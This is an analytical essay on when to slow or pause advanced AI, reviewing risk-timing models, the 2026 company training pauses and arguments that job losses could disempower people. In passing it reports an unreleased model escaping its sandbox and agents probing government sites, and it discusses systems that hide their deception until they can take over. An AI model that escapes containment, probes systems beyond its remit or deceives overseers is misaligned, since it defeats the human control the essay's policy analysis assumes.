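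Trammell and Aschenbrenner include a similar case, in which safeguards improve at a fixed pace and faster technology reduces the chance of survival to zero. They reply that slowing down lowers cumulative risk only if the policy failure is severe and lasts long enough to outweigh the benefits of speed. But they also cite work by Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who argue that governments' response to existential risk is far from optimal even if one discounts the future as economists normally do.

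The failure could easily be severe for AI. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that the danger from artificial general intelligence depends partly on market structure and on the institutions that make developers choose between speed and safety. Growth alone changes neither, so an official who wants to rely on it should also explain how rivals will reach an agreement.

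### Risk from technology instead of consumption

Thorstad also doubts that reducing risk is as valuable as Bostrom claims. He considers the Kuznets curve the best argument that the dangerous period will end, but he rejects it. According to Harris, Thorstad objects that the 2020 model made consumption the source of danger, while the most worrying risks probably come from technology itself. For example, people could consume less and still know how to make a deadly virus.

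Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their newer model answers this, since technology now raises the hazard rate directly. It does so only partly, because it still assumes that sacrifices reduce risk faster than technology raises it (β > α). If no amount of money could stop a determined group from using a widely known recipe, β would not exceed α and the curve would never turn down.

There is a little evidence about β. Shulman and Thornley estimate that spending $400 billion over ten years would cut the risk of existential catastrophe in that decade from 1.85% to 1.75% or less. That would remove about 5% of the risk for 0.06% of the world's consumption, which implies a β of at least 87. The first precautions may therefore be very cheap for what they achieve. But the estimate relies on educated guesses, and the later, harder precautions could be much less effective. Nobody has a comparable estimate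 of α.

### A high peak

A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suggests that the argument for faster growth may fail if risk peaks very high, as it might with artificial general intelligence. If risk is low today and reaching safety requires going through a far more dangerous period, staying at the current level of development looks attractive.

In the model with only state risk, a high peak in risk is a reason to pass through it quickly. The height of the peak matters more when comparing the total risk of advancing to a safe world with the risk of staying at today's level of technology. Suppose that advancing carries a total risk of 20%, while today's technology carries 0.1% a year. Staying put is then safer for about 220 years and more dangerous after that. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that, contrary to a common assumption, concern for the near future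 can be a better reason to slow down than concern for the distant future.

The commenter also notes that people worried about extinction mostly work on raising the share of resources that goes to safety rather than on slowing growth. In the model, raising that share lowers the whole risk curve, and a society can do it at any rate of growth.

### Speeding up AI alone

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result applies to what they call a sector-neutral acceleration, in which the same inventions arrive in the same order but sooner. Faster AI development would be sector-neutral only if medicine, law and safety research sped up with it.

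Suppose that releasing a powerful AI system today would carry a 40% risk of catastrophe, and that safety research halves this risk every three years. If the system arrives in six years, the risk is 10%. If developers double the speed of capabilities work alone, the system arrives in three years with a risk of 20%. If safety research also goes twice as fast, the risk is 10% again, and the world spends three fewer years exposed to other dangers. Only the last case resembles the acceleration in the paper.

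AI might speed up the other fields too, by helping researchers design vaccines or test the next AI system. The order of advances would still matter, because a system that could help engineer a virus would be much more dangerous a year before it helped build a virus-detection network than a year after. Legislatures and treaty negotiators may also stay slow while laboratories get faster, as in the treaty example. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that supporting protective technologies while discouraging dangerous ones could reduce risk more than any change in overall speed.

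### Which kind of risk AI poses

AI creates both state risk and transition risk. A model whose weights anyone can download creates state risk, because somebody may misuse it in any year and nobody can recall it. Training a system much more capable than any before it creates transition risk, because its developers don't yet know what it will do.

Gan applies the distinction to a company that develops increasingly powerful AI, and assumes, rather than estimates, that each kind accounts for half of the danger at full speed. If safety research achieves nothing, cutting capability research from 50% of the company's computing power to 7.7% raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because development takes 30 months instead of 18 and the company spends longer with each dangerous model.

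A twelve-month pause at the start, by contrast, lowers the chance by 4.7 points even if nobody learns anything. The early models are not very dangerous, and computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the company later passes through the dangerous levels faster. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises the risk. These results assume that faster steps are not disproportionately dangerous. If they were, catching up after a pause could cancel the benefit.

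The results change when safety research works. Gan tried ten versions of how it might work, and rules that set minimum shares of computing power for safety research and for customers lowered the chance of catastrophe by 15 to 71 percentage points. Most of the benefit of slower growth therefore comes from what researchers learn in the extra time.

This suggests a test for whether to delay a particular AI system. At a state risk of 0.1% a year, a one-year delay adds about 0.1 percentage points of risk. If releasing the system carries a 5% risk, the delay improves the odds of survival as long as a year of testing would cut that risk to below 4.9%. But if dangerous AI systems are already in wide use and have raised state risk to 1% a year, testing has to cut the release risk by a full percentage point. Delays therefore add the least risk before dangerous systems spread. Such a delay is compatible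 with faster growth in everything else, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner support measures to reduce risk if they are well targeted and slow general progress only a little.

Records of accidents and misuse could help show which kind of risk is larger. If serious incidents with a model continue at the same monthly rate long after its release, most of the risk comes from having the model in the world. If they cluster in the first weeks and then become rare, most of it comes from introducing something new. Researchers could test whether rushing is dangerous by checking whether developers discover more serious flaws after release when they have left less time between models. The best comparison would be between models from the same company, because companies that leave more time may also be more careful in other ways.

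It would also help to know whether safety methods that work on one model still work on the next, because time spent on research protects people later only if the results carry over. Gan thinks any regulator who wants to promise limits on both risk and delay needs to know this and how much safety research reduces the danger.

Incident records would be a poor guide to the risk of an AI takeover, though, because a system might behave well until it was capable enough to succeed.

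## Whose lives count, and how long it pays to wait

The test for whether to delay an AI system included only risks to civilisation, not ordinary deaths. About 170,000 people die every day, and a sufficiently capable AI might find cures in time to save some of the people who would die during a delay.

How much those deaths matter depends on whose lives count. On the person-affecting view, only effects on people who already exist matter, while the impersonal view also includes people who might come to exist. Extinction is terrible on either view, since it would kill eight billion people. But on the impersonal view, the loss also includes everyone who might have lived later, so the deaths of one generation during a delay are a small loss by comparison.

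Bostrom could justify delays of millions of years in "Astronomical Waste" because he took the impersonal view. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he takes the person-affecting view. He asks when existing people should want developers to launch superintelligence (roughly, AI far more capable than people at almost everything). For most of the cases he considers, his answer is within a few years.

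### The 97% threshold

Bostrom assumes that the average person alive today has 40 years left. If superintelligence went well, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. Life expectancy would then be 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

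(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

The threshold falls to 33% if superintelligence adds only 20 years to the average life, because 1 − 40/60 is about 33%. The 97% threshold therefore depends on AI stopping people from ageing, much as the acceptable risk in Jones's model rose when AI halved the death rate.

The calculation also treats a 1,400-year life as worth 35 times a 40-year one. Few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, which suggests they value later years less. Using Bostrom's middle estimate from health economics lowers the threshold only to about 93%. But that estimate comes from research on ordinary lifespans and may be a poor guide to the value of a thousandth year.

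The 97% threshold compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom does not recommend accepting that much risk, since people have other choices, such as waiting. At a 90% risk, an immediate launch gives an average of 140 years of life, compared with 40 without a launch. But if safety research cut the risk by a fifth every year, waiting ten years would raise the average to about 990. Anyone who could wait would be foolish to launch at 90%, even though that is below the threshold.

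### How long existing people should wait

A simple formula shows how long to wait. Suppose the risk of catastrophe at launch starts at p₀ and falls at a rate s while researchers work on safety, so that after t years it is p = p₀ × e^(−st). Meanwhile people die at a rate m. The chance that someone alive today lives to see a successful launch is

e^(−mt) × (1 − p)

Waiting slightly longer costs m × (1 − p), the chance of dying first times the chance that the launch would have succeeded. It gains s × p, the fall in the risk of catastrophe. As the risk falls, the gain shrinks and the cost grows. The best time to launch is when they are equal:

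m × (1 − p) = s × p, so p = m/(m + s)

The risk takes this long to fall that far:

t = (1/s) × ln(p₀ × (m + s)/m)

If the risk is already below m/(m + s), the best time is now.

If existing people have an average of 40 years left to live, m is 1/40, or 2.5% a year. If the risk p₀ starts at 30% and falls at a rate s of 20% a year, they should want a launch once it reaches 0.025/0.225, or about 11%, which takes about 5 years. At the start, waiting gains 6 percentage points a year and loses only 1.75.

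Bostrom's own formula also counts the years people live before the launch and their small risk of death afterwards, which changes the answer only to 5.1 years. His formula gives these waits, in years, for other levels of risk and speeds of safety progress:

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 2% a year | 10% a year | 20% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
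| 20% | 0 | 0.7 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 0 | 9.4 | 7.3 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 20 | 14 | 9.4 | 4.6 | 1.9 |

Fast safety progress shortens the wait because researchers soon finish most of the work. Very slow progress can also shorten it, because people would die during the wait while safety barely improved. The wait is longest between these extremes, when the initial risk is high and safety improves slowly but steadily.

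These waits are probably too short, because the model uses an annual death rate, m, of 2.5%. About 62 million people actually die each year, roughly 0.75% of the world's population, since most people are far from the end of their lives. Setting m to 0.75% raises the wait in the first example from 5 years to about ten and a half. The true answer is somewhat lower, because today's population would age during the wait, but still well above 5 years.

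Discounting the future can lengthen or shorten the wait, depending on how good life would be after a successful launch. The table shows the best wait in years when the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year.

| Quality of life after launch | No discounting | 3% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Same as today | 9.4 | 11.3 |
| Twice as good | 9.2 | 6.7 |
| Ten times as good | 9.1 | 4.1 |

If the launch only makes lives longer, most of its benefits are centuries away, so an impatient person cares less about them and more about not dying soon. If it also makes life much better, the benefits start at once and an impatient person wants them early. In this example, the best wait would still be about three and a half years even if life after launch were infinitely good, because people first have to survive the launch.

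The best time to launch also differs between existing people, which an average doesn't show. In the first example, where the risk starts at 30%, someone with ten years left to live should want an immediate launch, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait nearly seven years. Poor people have less to lose and more to gain than rich people. Bostrom concludes that giving extra weight to the worst off would usually shorten the wait.

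### Why the pause should come late

The discussion so far has assumed that the risk falls at a steady rate. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence but before they deploy it widely. At that point researchers can test the system itself under controlled conditions, instead of studying only weaker ones, and can use it to help with their research. The easiest improvements would come in the first weeks or months, and progress would then slow.

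If researchers can cut the risk by 10% a year before the system exists and by 70% in the first year afterwards, a month of work on the real system achieves nearly as much as a year of work before it. In many of his scenarios the best plan, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach the capability quickly and then pause for a few months or years.

The pause should not last too long, because systems close to superintelligence could make the world more dangerous during it, for example by helping people build biological weapons. The plan also requires someone who is able to pause development once systems reach that level. If several companies reach it at about the same time, hurrying through the first stage may leave no opportunity to pause.

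### When future people count

A planner who cares only about whether civilisation survives can use the same formula with a different m. Ordinary deaths don't end civilisation, so for this planner the only danger in waiting is the yearly risk of some other catastrophe. If that risk is 0.1%, the planner should launch when the risk from AI has fallen to 0.001/0.201, or about 0.5%. If the risk from AI starts at 30% and falls at the same rate of 20% a year, it takes about 20 years to reach that level.

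| Launch | Chance that a person alive today sees a successful launch | Chance that civilisation survives |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 70% | 70% |
| After 5 years | 79% | 89% |
| After 20 years | 60% | 97% |

Both groups prefer waiting 5 years to launching now, but they disagree about waiting another 15. Those extra 15 years raise civilisation's chance of survival by 8 percentage points and lower an existing person's chance of benefiting by 19. Someone who weighted the two chances equally would wait about 8.4 years.

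The disagreement grows when safety research is slow. If the risk falls at 5% a year instead of 20%, existing people should want to launch at once, while the planner should wait about 55 years. The disagreement shrinks if the world is dangerous even without superintelligence. With a background risk of 1% a year instead of 0.1%, the planner should wait about 9 years instead of 20.

The formula gives the planner no reason to care about the roughly 1.2 billion people who would die during a 20-year wait. It treats all successful launches as equally good, and it assumes that everybody knows the risk and how fast research will reduce it. It also assumes that safety improves simply because time passes, even if companies spend that time making their systems more powerful, and that one person can choose the launch date for the whole world.

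### Objections to Bostrom's view

Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. But patients choose surgery for themselves, while a launch would put everyone at risk, including people who had refused. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent. He accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, but he thinks developers should at least have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. A supporter of an early launch could reply that nobody consents to dying of old age either, although no developer would be causing those deaths.

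Haggstrom also doubts that the model describes what people want. He expects most people would reject even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a thousand-year life. He is particularly troubled that the paper favours launching immediately in some cases with a 95% risk. In these cases, safety research achieves almost nothing, so waiting would barely reduce the risk. Never launching gives people 40 years on average, and launching gives them 70. But launching means a 5% chance of about 1,400 years and a 95% chance of immediate death, which many people would refuse.

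Other critics point out that people want their children to live happily and humanity to continue. Bostrom replies that concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, but younger people may want an earlier one to save their parents and grandparents. This reply doesn't cover the wish for humanity to continue, which he leaves for a separate analysis. Someone may care less about people in the year 3000 than about her own family and still think it would be terrible if nobody were alive then.

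This leads to the complaint that the person-affecting view settles the answer in advance. Haggstrom accuses Bostrom of leaving himself room to disown any reckless conclusion by saying that he was only exploring one view. Bostrom has replied to critics that he does not endorse the person-affecting view as a complete account of ethics. He considers it one plausible part of a more complicated position and thinks it is worth finding out what each part implies. He adds that his earlier papers explored the impersonal view in the same way, and that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on people in the distant future.

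Bostrom's defence is reasonable for a philosophy paper, but a government would need to combine the views before acting. Concern for future people can change the decision even if existing people count for more. If the risk starts at 30% and falls at 5% a year, someone who weights existing people's chances at 70% and civilisation's at 30% should wait about three years, while someone who counts only existing people should not wait.

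<br>

The formula counts every failure as death, but some outcomes might be worse. One critic fears that powerful people would align AI with their own wishes and use it to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If a failed launch meant, instead of death, 1,400 years of life as bad as life after a successful launch would be good, the threshold would fall from 97% to about 49%.

People might also live longer without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that better treatments for ageing would justify a longer wait. If medicine cut the death rate from 2.5% a year to 0.25%, the 5-year wait in the first example would rise to about 16 years. He thinks such a breakthrough is most likely if superintelligence is still decades away. A government that took his argument seriously would therefore have a good reason to spend more on research into ageing, which would save lives, including those that would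 otherwise be lost during a delay.

### Waiting in order to learn

Research can show how dangerous a system is as well as make it safer. Bostrom models this with an official who thinks seven levels of risk, ranging from 1% to 99% and averaging 50%, are equally likely. From time to time she tests the system, and the probability that it fails a test equals its actual risk. If the first test came immediately, a pass would lower her estimate to about 20% and a failure would raise it to about 80%. She should therefore choose a rule for responding to the results instead of fixing a launch date in advance. Systems that keep passing can launch early, while those that keep failing have to wait.

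The tests are useful only if a failure can stop the launch. Officials can end a delay at any time but can't undo a catastrophe. Suppose a system has a 30% chance of killing everyone, and a year of testing would catch four out of five deadly systems. If developers could repair a dangerous system within five years of catching it, the chance that an existing person lives to see a successful launch would rise from 70% to 89%, after allowing for deaths during the tests and repairs.

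In Acemoglu and Lensman's model of gradual adoption, irreversible harm is a reason to start slowly, and faster growth can justify slower adoption. If a technology's potential damage is large and grows with its productivity, faster growth puts more at stake before anyone knows whether the technology is dangerous.

Houlden adds pauses to Jones's model of how long to run a dangerous AI, and also lets the economy grow by 2% a year without AI. This growth alone makes a planner more cautious, because people no longer depend on the AI for all their growth. In one case, the best length of time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15.

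He then considers a six-month pause before running an AI that brings 30% annual growth and a 1% annual risk of extinction. The pause cuts the annual risk to 0.95% or 0.9%. It improves welfare only if extra consumption keeps much of its value as people get richer, and either the planner discounts the future very little or the risk falls to 0.9%. Otherwise, the delay to growth lowers welfare more than the added safety raises it. In the best case, the pause raises the value of the future by 3.27%.

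When Houlden let the planner choose the length of the pause, the best choice was often not to pause. In August 2025 he reported that, because of an error, the code behind those results had found local optima instead of the best overall choice. With the corrected code, pausing is the best choice in additional cases, so the original results aren't reliable evidence that pausing is rarely worthwhile. He also warns that a pause without investment in safety research is unlikely to make AI safer.

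### The company pauses of 2026

Two leading AI companies slowed down in 2026. OpenAI paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, according to Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. It stopped training its most advanced models again in September, the second pause in three months according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

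According to Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026), OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". That condition resembles Bostrom's rule of choosing the date based on evidence. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) dates the pause to September 20 through October 1. The company also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not meet OpenAI's safety standards.

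Anthropic delayed training its next model from November to January, though not in response to any particular incident. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei could extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress on safety and security by January.

Amodei's reason for slowing down now is similar to Bostrom's reason for pausing late. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and he believes an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk.

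A six-week pause in Anthropic's training of new models delays dangerous AI by much less than six weeks. The AI Futures Project estimates a median delay of two to three days, although Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the pause, and its researchers can still use existing models.

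Amodei has also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop more capable ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, if kept up as AI takes over more of the research, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and a wait of 60 to 90 days by about two months.

The effect on later milestones is larger, because each new model arrives later and so starts helping with the next one later. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days. Both delays are much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for.

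The effect on safety could still be larger than these estimates. In the first example, where a 30% risk falls at 20% a year, three more days of research would cut the risk by only 0.05 percentage points. But Anthropic gets six weeks to improve its security before it trains the new model, which could matter a lot if thieves would otherwise have stolen that model. The benefit depends on what the company does with the time, and outsiders can't easily check that. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wonders whether Anthropic had just finished training a model anyway and would use its computers for the next stage of development.

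### Why one company cannot wait as long as a planner

Unlike a planner, who can delay every launch, a company that waits delays only its own while its rivals carry on. StanislavKrym quotes Amodei as saying that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks of waiting would use up a large part of such a lead.

Suppose a careful company is three months ahead of a careless one. If the careful company launches first, the risk of catastrophe is 20%, falling at 20% a year. If the careless company launches first, the risk is 40%. Waiting three months lowers the careful company's risk to 19%, but waiting any longer lets the rival launch and raises the risk to 40%. The careful company should wait no more than three months, even if it cares only about existing people's chances of survival. A planner with the same goal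 and control over both companies would have the careful company launch after almost three years.

The example assumes that the careful company is safer. Every company has a reason to believe this about itself, and if several are wrong, each will hurry to stop the others for no benefit. A company's delay can also do more good than the example allows if rivals copy it. Amodei hopes that responsible companies will attract the best staff and put pressure on others to follow. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rival laboratories, but Siddiqui (2026) notes in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that the laboratories may struggle to agree.

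Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. The AI Futures Project has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). If it would otherwise arrive in 2028, that is a 12-year wait, which falls between the 5 years that suit existing people in the first example and the 20 that suit a planner concerned only with civilisation.

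Bostrom warns that a long government-imposed pause could push research into secret military programmes or to countries that refuse to take part. Computers would keep improving during the pause, so progress could be dangerously sudden when it ended. A temporary ban might also become permanent, which would be a disaster for existing people who need the cures AI could bring. He sees more promise in a limited agreement if American and Chinese projects are equally advanced when they get close to building dangerous systems. Both countries could suspend their largest training runs for a fixed period, while inspectors check that the biggest data centres are idle.

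## Whether job losses change the long-run outcome

The calculations about when to launch assume that a successful launch would benefit everyone alive. But somebody would have to decide to give a bus driver in Ohio the new medicines. She has some influence over such decisions today because she votes, spends money and does work that her city needs. If AI drives the buses and does most other jobs, she may have only her vote. Widespread job losses could affect who holds power and who gets resources for centuries, so even someone who judges policies only by their long-run effects might have a reason to protect jobs.

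### How people could lose power along with their jobs

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that companies and governments serve people's interests partly because they depend on people. About 60% of American output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, so firms mostly make things that people want and can afford. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gives even a dictator a reason to run schools and avoid provoking a revolt. AI could end this dependence step by step:

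1. Firms replace workers with AI because competitors that do so have lower costs.
2. Wages shrink as a share of national income. Ordinary people buy less of what the economy produces, and a strike no longer stops production.
3. The government gets most of its revenue from AI companies, so it has less reason to keep its citizens educated, healthy and content.
4. AI takes over much of policing, surveillance and warfare. Rulers no longer have to worry that soldiers will refuse an order, and they can break up a protest before it grows.
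5. Companies use their wealth to change laws and public opinion in ways that speed up all of this.

If each company and government just keeps up with its rivals, that is enough to produce the outcome, even if no AI rebels and nobody plans it.

In the milder version, people live comfortably on dividends or government payments but have little influence over an economy that mostly serves other ends. In the worse version, AI-run companies outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and citizens of a very productive country can't afford to heat their homes. If the loss of influence is permanent, even the milder version counts as an existential catastrophe in Greaves's wide sense, though not in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's narrower one.

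Kulveit and colleagues cite the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who puts the chance of extinction in roughly this way at 50%, with most of the danger in the 2030s. His estimate is one person's judgment, and it is ten times the median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers.

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) expect companies to stop hiring for entry-level jobs first, then lay off workers in waves that move up the ranks. Once money can buy production that needs no workers, people without wealth have no way to earn any, so whoever is rich at that moment may stay rich indefinitely. This matters a great deal to someone who judges policy by its long-run results, because it would make a temporary distribution of wealth permanent.

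Governments still depend heavily on workers for tax revenue. In 2024, individual income and payroll taxes supplied about 84% of American federal revenue, and most of that came from pay. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) expect AI to erode this tax base as labour's share of income falls. They favour taxing economic rents, the profits beyond what makes an investment worthwhile, because such taxes don't discourage investment. A government that did this could stay rich, but it might then depend on a few very profitable AI companies, which worries Kulveit and colleagues.

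### What oil states suggest

Drago's original essay on the intelligence curse compares the problem to that of rentier states, which live off a natural resource such as oil instead of taxing their citizens. In Kuwait, one such state, citizens pay no income tax, get free health care and schooling, and mostly work for the government. They also had the Gulf's strongest elected parliament until 2024, when the emir dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. The government has since stripped tens of thousands of people of their citizenship, so Kuwaitis keep these generous benefits only as long as their rulers allow it.

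Norway has done much better. It was already a stable democracy with a capable civil service when oil companies made their first big discovery there in 1969. Its oil fund is now worth about $2 trillion, or more than $350,000 per Norwegian, and voters choose the politicians who control it.

Statistical studies disagree about whether oil itself does political harm. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed countries over many decades, in some cases back to the nineteenth century, and found no sign that countries became less democratic as they relied more on oil or minerals. Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the data and found that oil did hinder moves to democracy after the 1970s, when many governments took control of oil revenue from foreign companies. Menaldo argues in a later book that weak states suffer from an "institutions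 curse" and that oil helps them develop.

These results give a country like the United States some reason for hope, since it already has courts and elections in place. But oil is an incomplete test, because no oil state has ever had a population that nobody needed. Norwegians still work and pay taxes, and even Kuwait's rulers need human soldiers.

Oil states also show that doing necessary work doesn't always bring power. Migrants make up nearly nine in ten of Qatar's residents and do almost all the private-sector work, yet they have hardly any political influence, because the government can deport them and employers can find others. Workers gain power when they can organise and are hard to replace. AI could therefore weaken workers before it takes any jobs. A nurse who knows her hospital could switch to AI may accept a worse contract, which wouldn't change the employment figures.

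Existing government transfers also suggest that people can keep their share without working. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, point out that nearly every developed country makes large transfers to old, disabled and very poor people, although employers place little value on their labour. AGI is artificial general intelligence, which for Trammell and Ho includes robots that can do physical work. The example of the old is encouraging, but they are a special case because they vote in large numbers and the workers who pay for their pensions expect to grow old too. The owners of AI companies, who would help pay for transfers to unemployed workers, will not expect to need those transfers themselves.

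Another objection is that AI able to replace nearly everyone, including soldiers, could already do far worse than take jobs. On this view, losing control of such AI is the more urgent danger, and worrying about jobs is a distraction. That seems right if AI's abilities leap suddenly. If progress is slower, the two dangers overlap, because a government that no longer answers to its citizens may also take risks with AI that they would have refused.

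### How job losses change elections

Job losses can affect the long-run outcome sooner through elections, because voters choose the governments that will write the rules for powerful AI. The best evidence comes from earlier waves of job losses.

In *Importing Political Polarization?*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) compared American districts whose industries faced heavy competition from Chinese imports with less exposed districts. Local demand for imports might also have risen for unrelated reasons, so they used China's exports to other rich countries to isolate the effect of Chinese competition. The more exposed districts moved to the right. In a related note on the 2016 presidential election, they estimated that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania if Chinese competition had grown half as fast.

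Industrial robots seem to have had a similar effect. Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political Machinery*, estimated that Clinton would have won the same three states if exposure to robots had not increased in the years before the election. Trump won each of them by less than one percentage point, so many causes could each have been decisive. Neither study shows that displacement was the main reason he won.

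British voters responded to trade in much the same way. In *Global Competition and Brexit* (2018), Colantone and Stanig found that the Leave vote share was about two percentage points higher in regions with one standard deviation more exposure to Chinese imports. Leaving the European Union did nothing to reduce imports from China. Voters who have lost out may support a large change that has little to do with the cause of their losses.

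Hall (2026), in *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, expects a serious backlash against AI if unemployment rises by at least two percentage points and voters blame AI for it. He calls this threshold speculative and bases it on estimates that the president's party loses about one point of the vote for each extra point of unemployment. By those estimates, a two-point rise would have been enough to change the result in 2024. But the estimates mostly describe recessions, when output and employment fall together. Hall thinks people who lose their jobs during a boom will be furious at being shut out of it, but there are few past cases to test this against.

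The backlash would probably spread well beyond the unemployed. Hall cites the economist George Stigler, who noted in 1973 that downturns change the votes of far more people than they directly harm. One explanation is that voters judge the economy by how their friends, neighbours and people like them are doing. A plumber with plenty of work may still change her vote because her son can't find a first job.

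In May 2026, Hall saw only anxiety. At most 1% of Americans in a recent Fox News poll had named AI as the country's most important issue, and state bills on AI and work were modest. By late August, opposition to data centres had grown across the political spectrum. Byrne (2026) reports in *A Piece of the Machine* that both Senator Bernie Sanders and Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had called for a halt to new data centres. Unemployment had not risen by anywhere near two points, so the opposition must have had other causes. Hall thinks much of it comes from people disliking large building projects near them.

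### Where a backlash could lead

Angry voters could interrupt the process Kulveit and colleagues describe. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of their scenario and a similar one, points out that such accounts assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose power. But these voters' demands may do little for safety. Hall expects voters to call for bans on AI in particular sectors, a requirement that workers consent to automation, much higher taxes, and perhaps action against the largest AI companies. The first two measures would resemble the closed occupations option, which left dangerous systems in use.

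A backlash against AI might not save jobs. In *Help for the Heartland?*, Autor, Beck and colleagues (2024) studied Trump's 2018 and 2019 tariffs, which were partly a response to anger about Chinese imports. The tariffs had no significant effect on employment in the industries they protected, and other countries' retaliation led to job losses, mainly in farming. Support for Trump still rose in places where the tariffs protected local industries. A politician who bars AI from an occupation could likewise win votes there whether or not the rule saves jobs.

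A halt to building data centres would do more to limit the most powerful systems, because training them takes enormous computing power. But existing data centres would keep running, and companies could build new ones abroad.

In *Automation and Its Discontents*, the philosophers Sterri and Skjelbred propose using labour unrest over job losses to win a long-lasting international ban on research into advanced AI. Other philosophers have proposed waiting for an AI accident and using it to build support for a ban. Sterri and Skjelbred think this is unreliable, since companies could present a small accident as a fixable glitch, a large one might come too late, and a deceptive system might cause no accidents until it was strong enough to take over. They argue that mass job losses are harder to explain away. Unions already have millions of members and, unlike the small community of AI safety researchers,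 could put pressure on many governments at once.

The plan works only if displacement is fast. If it is slow, workers find other jobs, governments offer small concessions, and people who fail to find work may blame themselves. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore suggest that, in the short run, safety advocates might have to support faster automation and oppose measures that soften its effects, including basic income and labour protections.

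This is a disturbing proposal, and they raise many of the objections themselves, including that it may be wrong to deliberately let people suffer for an uncertain political benefit. They reply that society already lets firms replace workers when it is profitable, because automation usually benefits almost everyone in the long run. That defence is weak here because the plan aims to stop the automation before those benefits arrive, and it would withhold the help that makes the losses bearable.

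Unrest could also raise the risk of catastrophe. Unemployed biologists and programmers might be more willing to misuse AI, and an authoritarian government might come to power and refuse to cooperate with other countries. Sterri and Skjelbred accept that automation must alarm workers without causing chaos, but they think current adoption is slow enough to leave plenty of room to speed it up. Nobody has shown that a government, let alone a group of activists, could control unrest that precisely.

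The ban might also come too late, because laboratories can build dangerous systems long before most firms adopt AI. Sterri and Skjelbred answer that investors want profits, so companies have to sell useful products along the way, and those products will displace workers before any model threatens humanity. Events in 2026 count against this, since an unreleased OpenAI model had escaped its sandbox by August, while American unemployment was still 4.2% in June.

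The most serious problem may be that a union whose members fear replacement has strong reason to demand limits on using AI at work, but much less reason to demand limits on research. Sterri and Skjelbred themselves warn that a ban on deployment alone would be dangerous, because companies could keep building stronger systems and release them all at once when the ban ended. Workers might also drop the campaign if the government offered them generous wage insurance. A ban that covered research could also stop work on making AI safe, unless the unions distinguished safety research from other research.

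Unions and safety advocates could still cooperate without anyone making job losses worse. For example, both might support letting employees report dangerous practices or requiring tests before hospitals use an AI system.

### Whether other tools protect people better

When AI could do a job better and more cheaply, a worker keeps it only because a law reserves it for humans. She can stop production by going on strike, but only until the government repeals the law, so her job is about as secure as a government payment, which depends on the same politicians. Keeping people in work therefore does less to answer the disempowerment argument than it would if the work itself gave them power. Unlike a monthly payment, though, a job would still bring workers together with colleagues who might organise with them.

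Trammell and Ho compare ways of sharing AI's gains by how much control each gives people over capital (the machines and companies that produce the income). The table follows their order and adds reserved jobs for comparison.

| Tool | What people would have | How they could lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved jobs | A wage, and the power to strike | The government lets AI do the work |
| Universal basic income | A regular payment | The government cuts the payment |
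| Public wealth fund | Dividends or services from shares that the state owns | The government spends the fund or keeps the dividends |
| Universal basic capital | Their own shares, perhaps with votes | They sell the shares, or the government seizes them |
| Basic capital with "kill switches" | Machines that their owners can shut down | Someone disables the switches |

Trammell and Ho include the kill switches mainly to show how far the idea could go. Shutting down machines would work like a strike, but a system that let millions of people switch off parts of the economy would itself be dangerous.

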